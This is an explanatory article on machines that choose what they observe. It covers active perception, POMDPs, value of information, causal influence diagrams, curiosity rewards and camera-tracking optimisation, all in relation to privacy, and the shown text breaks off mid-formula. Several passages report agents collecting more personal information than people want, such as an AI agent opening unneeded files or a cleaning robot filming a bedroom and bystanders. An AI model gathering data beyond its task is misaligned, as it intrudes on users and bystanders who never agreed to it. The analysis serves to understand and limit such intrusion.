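# Machines that choose what they observe: privacy, power and limits on sensing

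## What does it mean for a machine to choose what it observes?

In active sensing, a machine picks an action partly for the information that the action should bring. A camera bolted above a street doesn't do this, because the person who mounted it set its frame once and it records whoever walks through. A drone over the same street can follow only one of two people who part at the corner, and if its software picks which one, the machine has made a choice about a person. That choice affects what the drone records from then on, including any strangers near the person it follows.

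The idea comes from robotics, where researchers also call it active perception, and it originally had nothing to do with surveillance. If a robot could not see the knife on a cluttered kitchen table, roboticists wanted it to move its camera or shift the bowl hiding the knife.

### Sensing for a reason

Bajcsy (1988), in *Active Perception*, complained that machine perception had mostly meant analysing data that sensors had gathered passively. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote, noting that pupils adjust, eyes focus and heads move for a better view. She formally defined active sensing as a control problem. The machine needs a strategy for acquiring data, and that strategy depends on how the machine interprets the data it already has.

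A machine senses actively when it changes a sensor's position or settings according to a strategy. *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989) distinguishes this from the engineering term "active sensor", which means a sensor that emits energy and measures what comes back, as radar and sonar do. An ordinary camera emits nothing, but a machine can still use it actively. The paper also uses "sensing action" for an act that acquires data, as opposed to one that moves objects. In a broader sense that covers software as well as robots, a sensing action is any choice that changes what the machine observes next, such as zooming, switching on a microphone, querying a database or opening a file.

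*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) later built a definition around why, what, how, when and where an agent senses. Almost any intelligent machine settles at least one of these, so the list alone would exclude almost nothing. The "why" narrows the definition by requiring that the agent know why it wishes to sense, though the process the paper describes is fairly mechanical. The agent's current state generates an expectation (the knife is probably behind the bowl), and the expectation calls for an action that would test it. The definition expressly excludes a fixed control loop specified in advance.

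*Active Visual Perception*, a review by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025; published version October 2026), makes much the same distinction. A mobile robot receives new images all along its route, but these may be only a by-product of the journey. A camera on a preset path also gets a changing view, but it isn't sensing actively. The same path would count as active sensing if the machine had chosen it to reveal a hidden area or keep a target visible, and then used the images in a later decision. Two machines could therefore make identical movements and collect identical footage while only one of them was sensing actively.

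That consequence is a problem for outside observers, who cannot see why the machine moved. An auditor who can rerun the software can test whether the machine would have made the same movement if it had brought no information. The difference matters to the people below even when the footage is the same. They can learn to avoid a preset path because it does not change, but a machine that moves to gain information will go elsewhere tomorrow if the information it lacks is elsewhere.

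### Who holds the choice

Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, argue that asking what an agent controls is more useful than asking whether its sensing counts as active. They distinguish three levels of control. In mechanistic control, the agent spends energy to physically shape the signal that reaches its sensor, for example by turning a camera or sending out a sonar pulse. In strategic control, what the agent has just sensed, together with its internal state, changes how it senses next. It may redirect the sensor or give more processing to one part of the input, as a listener does when picking out one voice in a loud room. Agentic control, the highest level, is the choice of how to sense at all. Its extent depends on which sensing policies are available to the agent and on its authority to choose among them.

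A radar antenna that repeats the same sweep whatever echoes return has mechanistic control but no strategic control. Tummala and Hartmann still call this active sensing, but Bajcsy and colleagues would not. Researchers also disagree about attention, where software concentrates on one region of a fixed image. Tummala and Hartmann count this as strategic control, while Li and colleagues exclude it because it changes how the evidence is processed, not the evidence itself. The disagreement matters for privacy because a fixed camera that runs face recognition on one man in a crowd singles him out without taking any sensing action. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a study of robot tutors, uses Dietrich and colleagues' distinction between sensing, interpreting and sharing. A sensing action belongs to the first of these stages, and a machine cannot share data it never acquired, though it may sometimes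 infer them from other data.

A human can hold some or all of the authority over a machine's sensing. A robot may steer itself until the terrain gets difficult and then hand over to an operator. A human may pick a site to inspect and let a drone work out how to reach and inspect it. In teleoperation, the human keeps the authority and delegates only the execution. People can also restrict a machine's authority by limiting its permitted actions, such as allowing a submarine to use only certain sonar frequencies. A robot that follows a trajectory written by someone else has no agentic control, however good its sensors are. Distinguishing these cases lets us ask who chose a particular intrusion.

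A PTZ camera stands in one place but can pan, tilt and zoom. The manufacturer Axis offers a "guard tour" that steps through preset positions, with an option to shuffle their order. The tour has only mechanistic control. Shuffling makes it less predictable but no more active, because nothing in the picture affects where the camera turns next. The same camera can use strategic control when it runs autotracking, which turns it to follow a moving person or vehicle. In its manual for the Q8685-E, Axis gives autotracking priority over the guard tour and notes that movement in excluded areas does not trigger it. In another Axis product, a guard with a joystick overrides the tracker. The company that wrote the rule, the owner who switched it on and the guard therefore share authority over where the camera points. Autotracking meets Li and colleagues' criterion because the camera turns in order to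 keep the target visible, though following motion could be seen as a fixed control loop of the kind Bajcsy and colleagues exclude.

A police drone also moves through space. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a police or emergency service launches a drone from a fixed station when a call comes in. If a dispatcher picks the address and the drone flies itself there, the dispatcher and the machine divide authority much as in the inspection example. The harder case comes after the drone arrives. If an officer marks a person on the screen and the drone keeps that person in frame, the officer has chosen the subject, but the machine chooses the viewpoints and therefore which back gardens and windows come into shot. If the software also picks the person, the machine has made both choices, and a complaint about the flight is mostly about the software and whoever deployed it.

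The owner of a home robot that runs all day agrees to a general purpose, perhaps on the day of purchase, and the robot then chooses each observation itself. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a proposal for companion robots with animal-like behaviour, lists as open research questions what such a robot should collect, when it should sense, how long it should keep the results, and how to protect information about bystanders as well as users. A bystander is a person whom the system senses but who neither uses nor operates it. A dinner guest, for example, has usually not agreed to being sensed.

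The last case is a software agent, which has no camera. It is now usually built on a language model and carries out tasks with tools such as search and file access. Mechanistic control fits it only by analogy, since opening a file moves nothing, but the upper levels fit well because the agent uses what it reads in one document to decide which to open next, within the permissions somebody gave it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, named two risks in its January 2026 report on agentic AI. An agent may process more personal information than its instructions require, or somebody may have connected it to databases that the task does not need. The first is a fault in how the agent uses its authority, and the second is a fault in how people granted it. Researchers have begun to audit the information agents acquire as well as what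 they later output, as in *PrivacyPeek* (2026).

### Belief, action, observation

The standard model of the loop in which such machines work is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) took it from operations research and set it out for artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They begin with a robot lost in an office building whose corridors look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but it has to act without knowing which.

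A POMDP lists the states the world could be in, the actions open to the agent, and the observations it could receive. It gives probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent will then observe, and it gives a reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief, which here means a probability for every possible state, and it chooses actions on the strength of that belief. The task objective is the quantity that its makers build or train it to maximise, in this model the expected total of reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the agent replaces its old belief *b* with a new one, *b′*:

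*b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)*

Here *T* is the probability that the action takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*, and *O* is the probability of the observation in that new state. The divisor makes the probabilities add up to one. The machine then uses the new belief to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and a goal on the third. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the other three squares. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it the wrong way, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities of being on each of the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to step east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is on the last square is 0.736, so the agent has learnt a good deal about its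 position from not seeing the goal.

The same arithmetic applies when the target is a person. Suppose a drone has lost someone in one of two alleys and gives each alley a probability of one half. It looks down the left alley with a detector that would spot the person nine times in ten (and, for simplicity, never gives a false alarm), and it finds nothing. The probability for the left alley falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent, and the probability for the right alley rises to about 91 per cent. The look was very useful for the task. It also filmed everybody in the left alley, but the calculation leaves them out unless a designer includes bystanders in the reward.

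Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A robot that stops to ask the way is delayed, and one that drives on may discover a dead end by crashing into it. Information counts in the model only to the extent that it should improve later reward, an amount that decision theorists call the value of information. A rule against needless looking is therefore harder to write, because it has to specify which movements count as looks and the model does not.

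### Two yardsticks for a wrongful observation

Whether a given observation was wrong is a further question. Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a European law that Britain has kept in its own version, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in its *Principles of Data Protection*, ties necessity to whether the organisation could reasonably have achieved its purpose in another way. For a drone, one question is whether it could have found the person from higher up.

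In its guidance on the principle, the ICO tells organisations not to collect personal data on the off-chance that it might be useful. This is in tension with active sensing, in which a machine chooses where to look without being sure that the observation will be useful. But the ICO does not require certainty. An employer may hold the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work in case of an accident, though probably not those of other staff. Another example, which is closer to tracking, suggests that a search may collect data on people who turn out to be the wrong ones. A debt collection agency looking for one debtor gathers information on several people with similar names and rules some of them out. It should then delete most of what it holds on those people, keeping only enough to avoid contacting them again.

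A purpose does little to limit what a machine observes if it is too broad. "Keep the district safe" permits almost any observation, while "find this lost child" excludes many. The ICO expects the same problem with general-purpose software agents, because their operators may define purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks.

Under contextual integrity, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed this account in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* because the leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about surveillance in public. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes. One of her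 examples is a video camera in a public place. People can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever watches the screen, so the camera changes a condition of the flow, even if any passer-by could see the same people, as its defenders say. A drone that follows one person plausibly changes the type of information as well, because it combines glimpses that a dozen strangers might each have had into a single record of where that person went.

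Nissenbaum denies that privacy means keeping data to a minimum, and whether a task needs some information can be a different question from whether observing it breaks a privacy norm. Suppose a software agent, told to order food for a party, opens a guest's medical letter, which is the only record of an allergy. The task may well need the letter, but most people would mind that the information has moved from a medical setting to a catering one. If the agent instead opens the wrong week of a shared office calendar, it sees information it didn't need but breaks no office norm.

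Data minimisation is probably easier to build into a machine than privacy norms, which are harder to write down, since a designer can state a purpose and count what the machine collected. Nissenbaum also concedes that raw signals such as mouse clicks, motion-detector pulses and bare GPS coordinates seem to carry no meaning and so escape privacy norms entirely, even though analysts can later infer revealing facts from them. Even so, *The danger of contextual integrity*, a 2025 critique, calls her theory perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. American state law still rests largely on notice and choice, which suits a website better than a street, where a person under a drone may have had no notice and no choice.

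### What a sensing choice settles

According to the Axis autotracking manual, when there is much movement at once, the camera follows the area with the most movement and stays with its object until the object stops or leaves the monitored area. This rule determines whom the camera watches and for how long. It would follow teenagers running for a bus, say, rather than the old man walking behind them, and they could escape it only by standing still or leaving the area. How closely the camera looks depends on zoom, and as Li and colleagues point out, zooming in gives more detail but narrows the field of view, so a closer look at one person tends to mean losing sight of others. Someone who has collapsed in a doorway and lies still produces no motion, so the camera will not turn to them and may swing away from the doorway to follow a cyclist. Some people may be glad to go unseen while others may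 die because of it, and the footage cannot be used to distinguish these cases because it records neither.

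## Why would an agent gather more information than people want it to have?

An agent that maximises a task objective chooses observations for their value of information, which is how much better it expects to do at the task if it observes something before deciding. Decision theorists have proved that this value is never negative for an agent that works alone and uses no time or other resources to observe. Such an agent's objective therefore never gives it a reason to turn down an observation, even if the people being observed might want it to.

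For an observation *E* with possible results *e*, and a choice among actions *a*, the value is

*VoI(E) = Σₑ Pr(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)*

Here *EU* is expected utility, the score the agent expects from an action. In the first term, the agent sees the result and then picks the best action for it, and the sum weights each result by its probability. In the second, the agent has to pick a single action before seeing the result.

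### A robot outside a bedroom

Suppose a cleaning robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to somebody being in a bedroom. Cleaning scores +10 if the room is empty and −20 if it is occupied, and skipping the room scores 0. Without looking, the robot has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 from cleaning, so it cleans, and three times in ten it disturbs someone. With a perfect camera, it would clean only empty rooms and its expected score would be 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the camera is worth 6 points.

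A motion sensor that misses 5 per cent of occupants and gives no false alarms does almost as well. If it detects someone, the robot skips the room. If it detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to 0.015 ÷ 0.715, or about 2 per cent, and the robot cleans. Its expected score is still 7 points from the empty rooms, minus 0.015 × 20 = 0.3 points for sleepers who lay too still for the sensor to detect, which leaves 6.7.

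If both devices are free, the robot picks the camera for a gain of 0.3. The camera may also record who is in the bed, who is with them and which medicines are on the bedside table. None of this affects the calculation, and the gain would be the same if the camera could make out only a shape under a blanket. The 0.3 does reflect something occupants care about, since with the motion sensor the robot would wake somebody on about one visit in 67. Many people would probably accept that to avoid having a camera in the bedroom, but the objective has no term for this trade-off.

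The camera is most valuable, at 6.7 points, when the probability of an occupant is one third, because cleaning and skipping then have the same expected score. If the robot were 99 per cent sure that the room was empty, the camera would add only 0.2 points. Neither figure depends on how private the room is.

### Why free information never hurts on average

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent following standard decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Janina Hosiasson had already made the argument in a neglected 1931 paper, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

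Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to the fact that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums. In the bedroom, cleaning contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7 if the room is empty and 0.3 × −20 = −6 if it is occupied, while skipping contributes 0 either way. A robot that looks can clean only if the room is empty, for a total of 7 + 0 = 7, while a robot that doesn't look must choose one action for both cases and can get at most 7 − 6 = 1. An agent can always look and then do what it would have done anyway, so looking cannot leave it with worse options.

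The theorem concerns averages, so true information can still mislead on a particular day. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so they would stay in. A true report that it is not raining raises the expected value of going out from 7 to 10, so they go out. If the day is windy, they get 6 instead of 8. They should still have wanted the report, because planning to act on it was worth 9.3 on average, compared with 8 for staying in without it.

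According to Pettigrew, taking free evidence is always rationally permissible, and it is required when the agent thinks the evidence might make its present choice look wrong. The permission matters for bystanders because it covers private information the agent has no use for. For example, the medicines on a bedside table can't change whether a cleaning robot should clean. If the robot neither gains nor loses anything by looking at them, it is rationally permitted to look or not.

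Roughly, Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) counts one source of information as more informative than another if an agent can do at least as well with it whatever the stakes. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when the poorer source is a "garbling" of the better one, meaning that someone could reproduce its readings by adding noise to the better source's. The motion sensor is a garbling of the camera, because changing 5 per cent of the camera's "occupied" readings to "empty" would reproduce the sensor's readings. No choice of scores could therefore make the motion sensor the better device for this decision or for any other that depends on whether the room is occupied. A manufacturer who doesn't yet know what the robot will have to do has a reason to fit the camera.

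### When information harms the one who has it

According to Skyrms, the theorem assumes that observing something does not change what matters about it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to make sure. The theorem also assumes the agent is certain that it will reason correctly from what it learns and then choose the best action. A machine with limited computing power may not meet this condition. If a detailed image takes so long to process that the planner runs out of time and returns a poor route, the robot would have done better with a cruder sensor.

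Attention can also have a cost. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) follows the usual economic model, in which an agent may learn as little as it likes but its costs rise as it learns more. It stops when the cost of another observation would exceed the benefit. Many Bayesians deny that this is an exception. Wheeler summarises their view: every supposed counterexample hides a cost of learning, which the agent should weigh against the benefit. But an observation is "free" in this theorem when it has no cost that the agent counts, and the robot won't count a sleeper's loss of privacy unless somebody makes it do so.

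In games, however, extra information can hurt an agent, because other players respond to what it knows. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use the example of two firms that make the same product. If they choose their output at the same time, they earn the same profit. If one firm, the follower, can see the other's output before choosing its own, the other firm produces more because it knows the follower will see this and cut back. If the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing, the follower's profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples of games in which information benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or nobody.

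The follower loses because the leader knows that the follower will look. If the follower had looked in secret, the leader would have had no reason to produce more. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the usual comparison is unsound because it compares two different games. When he places both situations inside one larger game, a player cannot end up worse off if only that player's information improves. This is not reassuring for people under observation, because if they avoid a drone that they can hear, its operator can either watch less or buy a quieter drone, and the theory gives no general reason to prefer watching less.

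### Predicting what an agent will try to find out

A designer can work out some of this in advance by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of the agent's decision, its utility and the other variables that matter, with arrows running from causes to effects. An arrow into the decision means the agent sees that variable before it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Arrows run from the person's physical activity to their fitness, which is the utility, and to the step count on their tracker. Others run from the step count to the recommendation, which is the decision, and from the recommendation to fitness. The system also sees an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone, but it does not see the activity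 itself.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for which variables such a system could benefit from observing. It applies to any variable that the decision does not itself affect. The designer draws an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and asks whether the variable could still carry news about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else that the agent sees. In symbols, the variable *X* has no value if

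*X ⊥ U | (Pa ∪ {D}) \ {X}*

where *U* is the utility downstream of the decision *D*, *Pa* is the set of variables that the agent sees, and ⊥ means that the graph blocks every path between *X* and *U*. News travels along a chain of arrows, or outwards from a common cause, until it reaches a variable that the agent already sees. Where two arrows meet at a common effect, the path is blocked until the agent sees that effect or something that follows from it. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake may set off an alarm, and the two have nothing to do with each other until it rings. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

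In the fitness example, physical activity passes the test, and so does the step count, which is a clue to physical activity. Walking distance fails because it adds no information beyond the step count. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that no test using only the graph could rule out more variables than this one. If a variable passes but the agent cannot see it, the agent may infer it from what it can see. If the diagram is incomplete, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, as a poker player might peek at an opponent's cards.

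A noisier sensor can give an agent more reason to learn about a person, as the bedroom example shows. The score depends partly on whether the room is occupied. A robot that has only the motion sensor can benefit from learning the occupant's usual bedtime, which helps it predict whether she is there. It can also benefit from learning how still she sleeps, which helps it judge whether a silent sensor means the room is empty. If a device showed for certain whether the room was occupied, both facts would be worthless to the robot.

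Everitt and colleagues describe a similar effect in a model that predicts university applicants' grades. They assume that race influences which high school a student attends and that the school influences the grade. While the model has access to the school, the student's race would not improve its predictions. If the designers hide the school to stop race from influencing the prediction through it, race becomes useful for predicting the grade, and the model would use it if it gained access.

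The graph shows whether an observation could be useful but not how useful, so a gain of 0.3 points would look the same as a gain of 300. The designer also has to know which variables affect which. Finally, the test covers only a single decision, while a robot that looks, moves and looks again makes many.

### Information as a reward in itself

So far the agent has gathered information only for its task. Some designers reward an agent for the information itself, usually for reducing the entropy of its belief. Entropy, *−Σ p log₂ p*, measures uncertainty in bits, and the expected reduction is called the information gain. The belief that the bedroom is occupied with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The perfect camera removes all of it, and the motion sensor removes 0.78 bits on average.

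Now suppose the robot's belief also covers which of four equally likely people is in the room, if anyone is. Identifying the person provides 2 bits of information when someone is there, which is three times in ten, so it provides 0.6 bits on average. The camera can identify the person, but the motion sensor cannot.

| Device | Expected score | Value of information for the task | Information gain |
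|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Motion sensor | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.78 bits |
| Camera that can identify people | 7 | 6 | 1.48 bits |

The camera is about 5 per cent more valuable than the motion sensor for the cleaning task. Under an entropy reward it is nearly twice as valuable, mostly because it can identify the occupant, which does not help with the cleaning. The designer could avoid this by rewarding only certainty about whether the room is occupied. The observations an entropy reward encourages therefore depend heavily on which variables the machine's belief includes.

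A curiosity reward is usually higher when an agent reaches observations that its own model predicted badly. In a home, those observations are likely to involve the people, because the furniture soon becomes predictable.

The two kinds of agent also stop at different points. A robot that looks only to do its task has nothing more to gain once no further result could change its decision, so it starts cleaning after the camera shows an empty room. Pettigrew reports a parallel theorem, published by Graham Oddie in 1997, for agents that value accurate beliefs in themselves. It shows that free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of such an agent's beliefs. The agent can keep gaining until it is certain of everything it has beliefs about, including what is in the drawers. A very broad task can have much the same effect. If an assistant has to anticipate whatever its owner may need, almost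 any fact could change some later decision.

### What the agent learns by accident

Much of what the bedroom camera records is a by-product that the robot isn't trying to collect and gets no reward for. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) explain in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that agents often act on models that leave out parts of the world, so their actions can have consequences nobody wanted. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase because its objective does not mention vases.

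Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend the idea of side effects from physical objects, such as vases, to beliefs. An epistemic side effect is a change in what some agent knows or believes that the acting agent's objective does not explicitly specify. Someone may form a false belief, lose knowledge they had, or learn something true that does harm, as when somebody finds out about a surprise party.

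This definition covers what a machine itself learns, though the method Klassen and colleagues build on it does not. They say that the agents whose beliefs change may be humans or machines, and they mention a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and so loses track of where they are. A robot that learns who sleeps in a bedroom while cleaning it also undergoes an epistemic side effect, but it gains knowledge instead of losing it.

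One method gives the robot an extra reward when it finishes its task, proportional to how well a human can expect to do afterwards. In a simulated kitchen, the robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another to cook a meal. Without the extra reward, it puts everything back in a single cupboard because that is quicker, and a human who looks for the dishes in their old place loses 7 points. With the extra reward, the robot gives up 4 points to return everything to its original place. In another test, the robot closes a cupboard to keep the human from seeing expired food, eating it and falling ill.

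In these experiments the robot sees everything from the start, so it has nothing to learn. The method penalises a side effect only if the effect lowers the human's expected score. It would not penalise a robot for finding a pregnancy test in the bathroom if neither the robot nor anyone else acted on the discovery. The robot must also know roughly what the human wants and how they will behave. Klassen and colleagues specified this by hand, but they suggest that later systems might infer people's goals from their behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. A robot might then have to watch people more closely to avoid misleading them.

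In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith let a planner weigh preferences about who believes what, for example that Bob should know where an object is now and Alice should not. The weights can be negative, so a designer could apparently penalise the planner for learning something itself. The researchers did not test this. Every preference in their experiments involves other agents' beliefs, and they adjusted the test problems so that the planner knew all the secrets from the start.

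### Do running costs keep sensing in check?

In practice, cameras drain batteries and images take time and computing power to process, which discourages a machine from looking at things without a reason. Even a tiny use of these resources is enough to stop the robot from making a separate trip to inspect the medicines, but not from capturing them in a picture it takes for another reason.

The operator's costs protect privacy much less reliably when the observation is useful, because they don't include the harm to the person observed. Suppose a camera is worth 0.3 points more to a robot's task than a motion sensor, but carries an extra penalty of 0.5 points for battery use. The robot uses the motion sensor, and the sleeper isn't filmed. If better hardware halves the extra penalty to 0.25, the robot switches to the camera, although filming harms the sleeper as much as before. The costs of cameras,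 storage and computing have fallen for decades, so this kind of protection tends to weaken over time.

The more intrusive option can even take less money, time or computing power. A robot that already carries a camera to find its way can point it at the bed with almost no extra effort, whereas a motion sensor is an extra part to buy. Waiting in the corridor until somebody comes out takes time, and blurring a face takes computing power. A software agent needs very little extra time or computing power to open one more file.

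An outsider also cannot safely infer restraint from a machine's record. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* points out that an observation an agent cannot make looks the same from outside as one that would take too many resources. A robot that has never filmed a bedroom because filming uses too much power may start after its next battery upgrade. The designer could instead deduct points from the robot's score for the sleeper's loss of privacy. If neither device otherwise lost the robot any points, a deduction of more than 0.3 points would make it choose the motion sensor, but somebody would have to decide that the sleeper's privacy was worth that much.

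## How do tracking systems decide where to point their sensors?

A tracking system makes much the same calculation as the robot outside the bedroom, but repeats it many times for a moving target. It predicts where the target will be once the camera has turned, picks a view, and uses the new picture to improve the next prediction. *Active Sensing for Search and Tracking* (Varotto, Cenedese and Cavallaro, 2021) reviews this method for drones, ground robots, radar scanners and pan-tilt cameras. Neural networks now do parts of this work, but the loop is still recognisable in systems from 2026.

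The review separates search, which lasts until a sensor first detects the target, from tracking, which follows. The two compete when there are several targets. A camera that stays on someone it has found cannot search for anyone else, and the longer it stays, the less certain the others' locations become.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a pan-tilt-zoom camera has lost track of a man in a square where a station entrance, a market and a playground lie in a row. The tracking system estimates a probability of 0.5 that he is at the station entrance, 0.3 that he is in the market and 0.2 that he is in the playground.

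The system first predicts where the target will be, using a motion model. Here the model gives the man a 20 per cent chance of walking to each neighbouring area before the camera can look again. The system then scores each view with a utility. In searches this is often the probability of spotting the target, which depends on the view and on the system's belief about where the target is. This camera would spot the man nine times in ten in the market or the playground when he is there, but only half the time under the canopy at the entrance.

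| Area | Belief | Prediction | Chance of spotting him if he is there | Score | Belief after a failed look at the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Market | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Playground | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The camera turns to the market, although the man is more likely to be at the entrance. If it doesn't see him, it updates its probabilities to those in the last column and repeats the process. The entrance then has the highest score, 0.26.

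Varotto and colleagues write the choice as an optimisation:

*u′ = arg max J(u | z₁, …, zₜ, sₜ), for u in A \ C*

Here *A* is the set of actions the machine can take, and *C* is the set of actions its constraints forbid. *J* is the utility, *z₁* to *zₜ* are the observations so far, and *sₜ* is the machine's current position and settings. Several machines can each solve this problem alone, pool their observations first, or choose their actions together.

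Many systems use information gain about the target's position as their utility, rather than the chance of spotting the target, and this can point the camera somewhere else. Suppose the man is in the market with probability 0.9 and in the playground with probability 0.1, and the camera would spot him nine times in ten in either place. A camera that maximises its chance of spotting him turns to the market. One that maximises information gain turns to the playground, because a look there yields 0.39 bits on average and a look at the market only 0.28. If the camera doesn't spot him in the playground, he is almost certainly in the market, but if it doesn't spot him in the market, the odds between the two places are roughly even. The camera that maximises information gain therefore films the children in the playground, even though the system estimates that he is probably in the market.

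The optimisation as written covers only the next step. Some systems plan several steps, carry out only the first and then plan again, which engineers call model predictive control. This helps when an uninformative view now leads to an informative one later, but it takes more computing power and needs an accurate model of how the target moves. An operator who wants to plan further ahead therefore has a reason to study how people in the area usually walk.

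### What the constraints protect

Varotto and colleagues list the constraints in 25 systems. Thirteen have none at all. The other twelve have the following, and a few have more than one:

| Constraint | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 5 |
| Limits on how the machine can turn or move | 4 |
| Staying in communication | 3 |
| Energy use | 2 |
| Flight time | 1 |
| Keeping a safe distance from the target | 1 |

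No system in the list limits how many people it incidentally sees, and none of the utilities in the review includes a penalty for seeing them. The closest thing to a limit is the drone's safe distance, but that applies to its target, and the drone was looking for radio tags. One robot, which decides where to turn its head during a conversation, earns more reward for having more people in view, especially people who are speaking. Those people are its targets rather than bystanders, but anyone standing nearby would also raise the score if the robot could fit them in view.

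For many of these systems the omission does no harm. A robot looking for a gas leak in an empty refinery has nobody to intrude on, and someone lost in a forest wants the drone to look everywhere. But the same mathematics applies on a shopping street, where the omission can do harm. Li and colleagues, whose review appeared five years later, do include privacy intrusion among the risks of an observation. They also point out that a closer view of a person can capture information unrelated to the task, and they list "minimum necessary observation" among the remaining research gaps.

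The optimisation can include such a limit. A designer could forbid every view of the playground by putting it into *C*, or allow the views and subtract a penalty from *J* for each. Varotto and colleagues call these hard and soft constraints, and recommend soft ones where a robot may temporarily break a rule to get a better measurement, for example by moving closer to its target. Under a soft constraint, the camera would therefore still film the playground whenever the expected gain in information outweighed the penalty.

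### Choosing among many cameras

A city control room may have a hundred cameras and enough computing power to analyse ten of them at once. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten, too many to compare. A greedy algorithm picks the single most useful camera, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes most to those already chosen until it has ten. This takes at most 955 evaluations.

This works well because of diminishing returns. If two cameras overlap, the second adds less than it would have added alone. Mathematicians call a utility *F* submodular if, for any set of cameras *S* inside a larger set *T*, and any further camera *c*,

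*F(S ∪ {c}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {c}) − F(T)*

If adding cameras also never reduces *F*, the greedy choice is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. Varotto and colleagues apply this bound to information gain, which has diminishing returns if the cameras' errors are independent once the target's position is known.

Suppose a control room can use two of three cameras to look for a man on a street. From west to east, the probabilities that he is in each of the street's four stretches are 0.22, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.22, and there is a 0.08 chance that he has left. The western camera covers the first two stretches, the central camera the middle two, and the eastern camera the last two. The greedy algorithm starts with the central camera because it covers the most, 0.48. Either of the others then adds only 0.22, for a total of 0.70. The best pair is the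 western and eastern cameras, which together cover 0.92. The greedy pair has 76 per cent of that coverage, which is close to the worst the algorithm can do with two cameras.

The returns diminish only for what the operator learns about the target. The tenth camera may add almost nothing to the search and still film a whole street of people whom the other nine missed. Because each camera adds at least a little, the algorithm keeps adding them until it reaches the limit of ten. Li and colleagues report that many studies also fix the number of observations in advance. If the designer subtracted a penalty for each bystander filmed, another camera could lower the total score. The algorithm could then stop early, but the 63 per cent guarantee would no longer hold in this form.

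Networks also have to decide when one camera should hand over tracking of a person to the next. Li and colleagues describe some designs in which fixed cameras follow everyone's position while cameras on robots move in for a close view of particular attributes. Researchers have tested that arrangement only in simulation. In another project, they trained an array of robotic cameras to reposition itself and tested, partly on real equipment, how well it detected and recognised faces, a measure that favours positions where faces are visible.

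### Learning to steer

A conventional pan-tilt-zoom (PTZ) tracker passes each picture through a chain of programs. One detects the objects, another predicts where the target is going, and a controller turns the camera. Each program needs tuning, and its errors carry over to the next. With reinforcement learning, a single neural network can replace the chain. The network tries camera movements, receives a reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour those that lead to more reward.

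Sandha, Balaji and colleagues (2023), in *Eagle*, trained such a network in a simulated open space 70 metres across. While the target is in the picture, the reward for each step is

*r = centring across × centring up and down × share of the picture × clipping − P*

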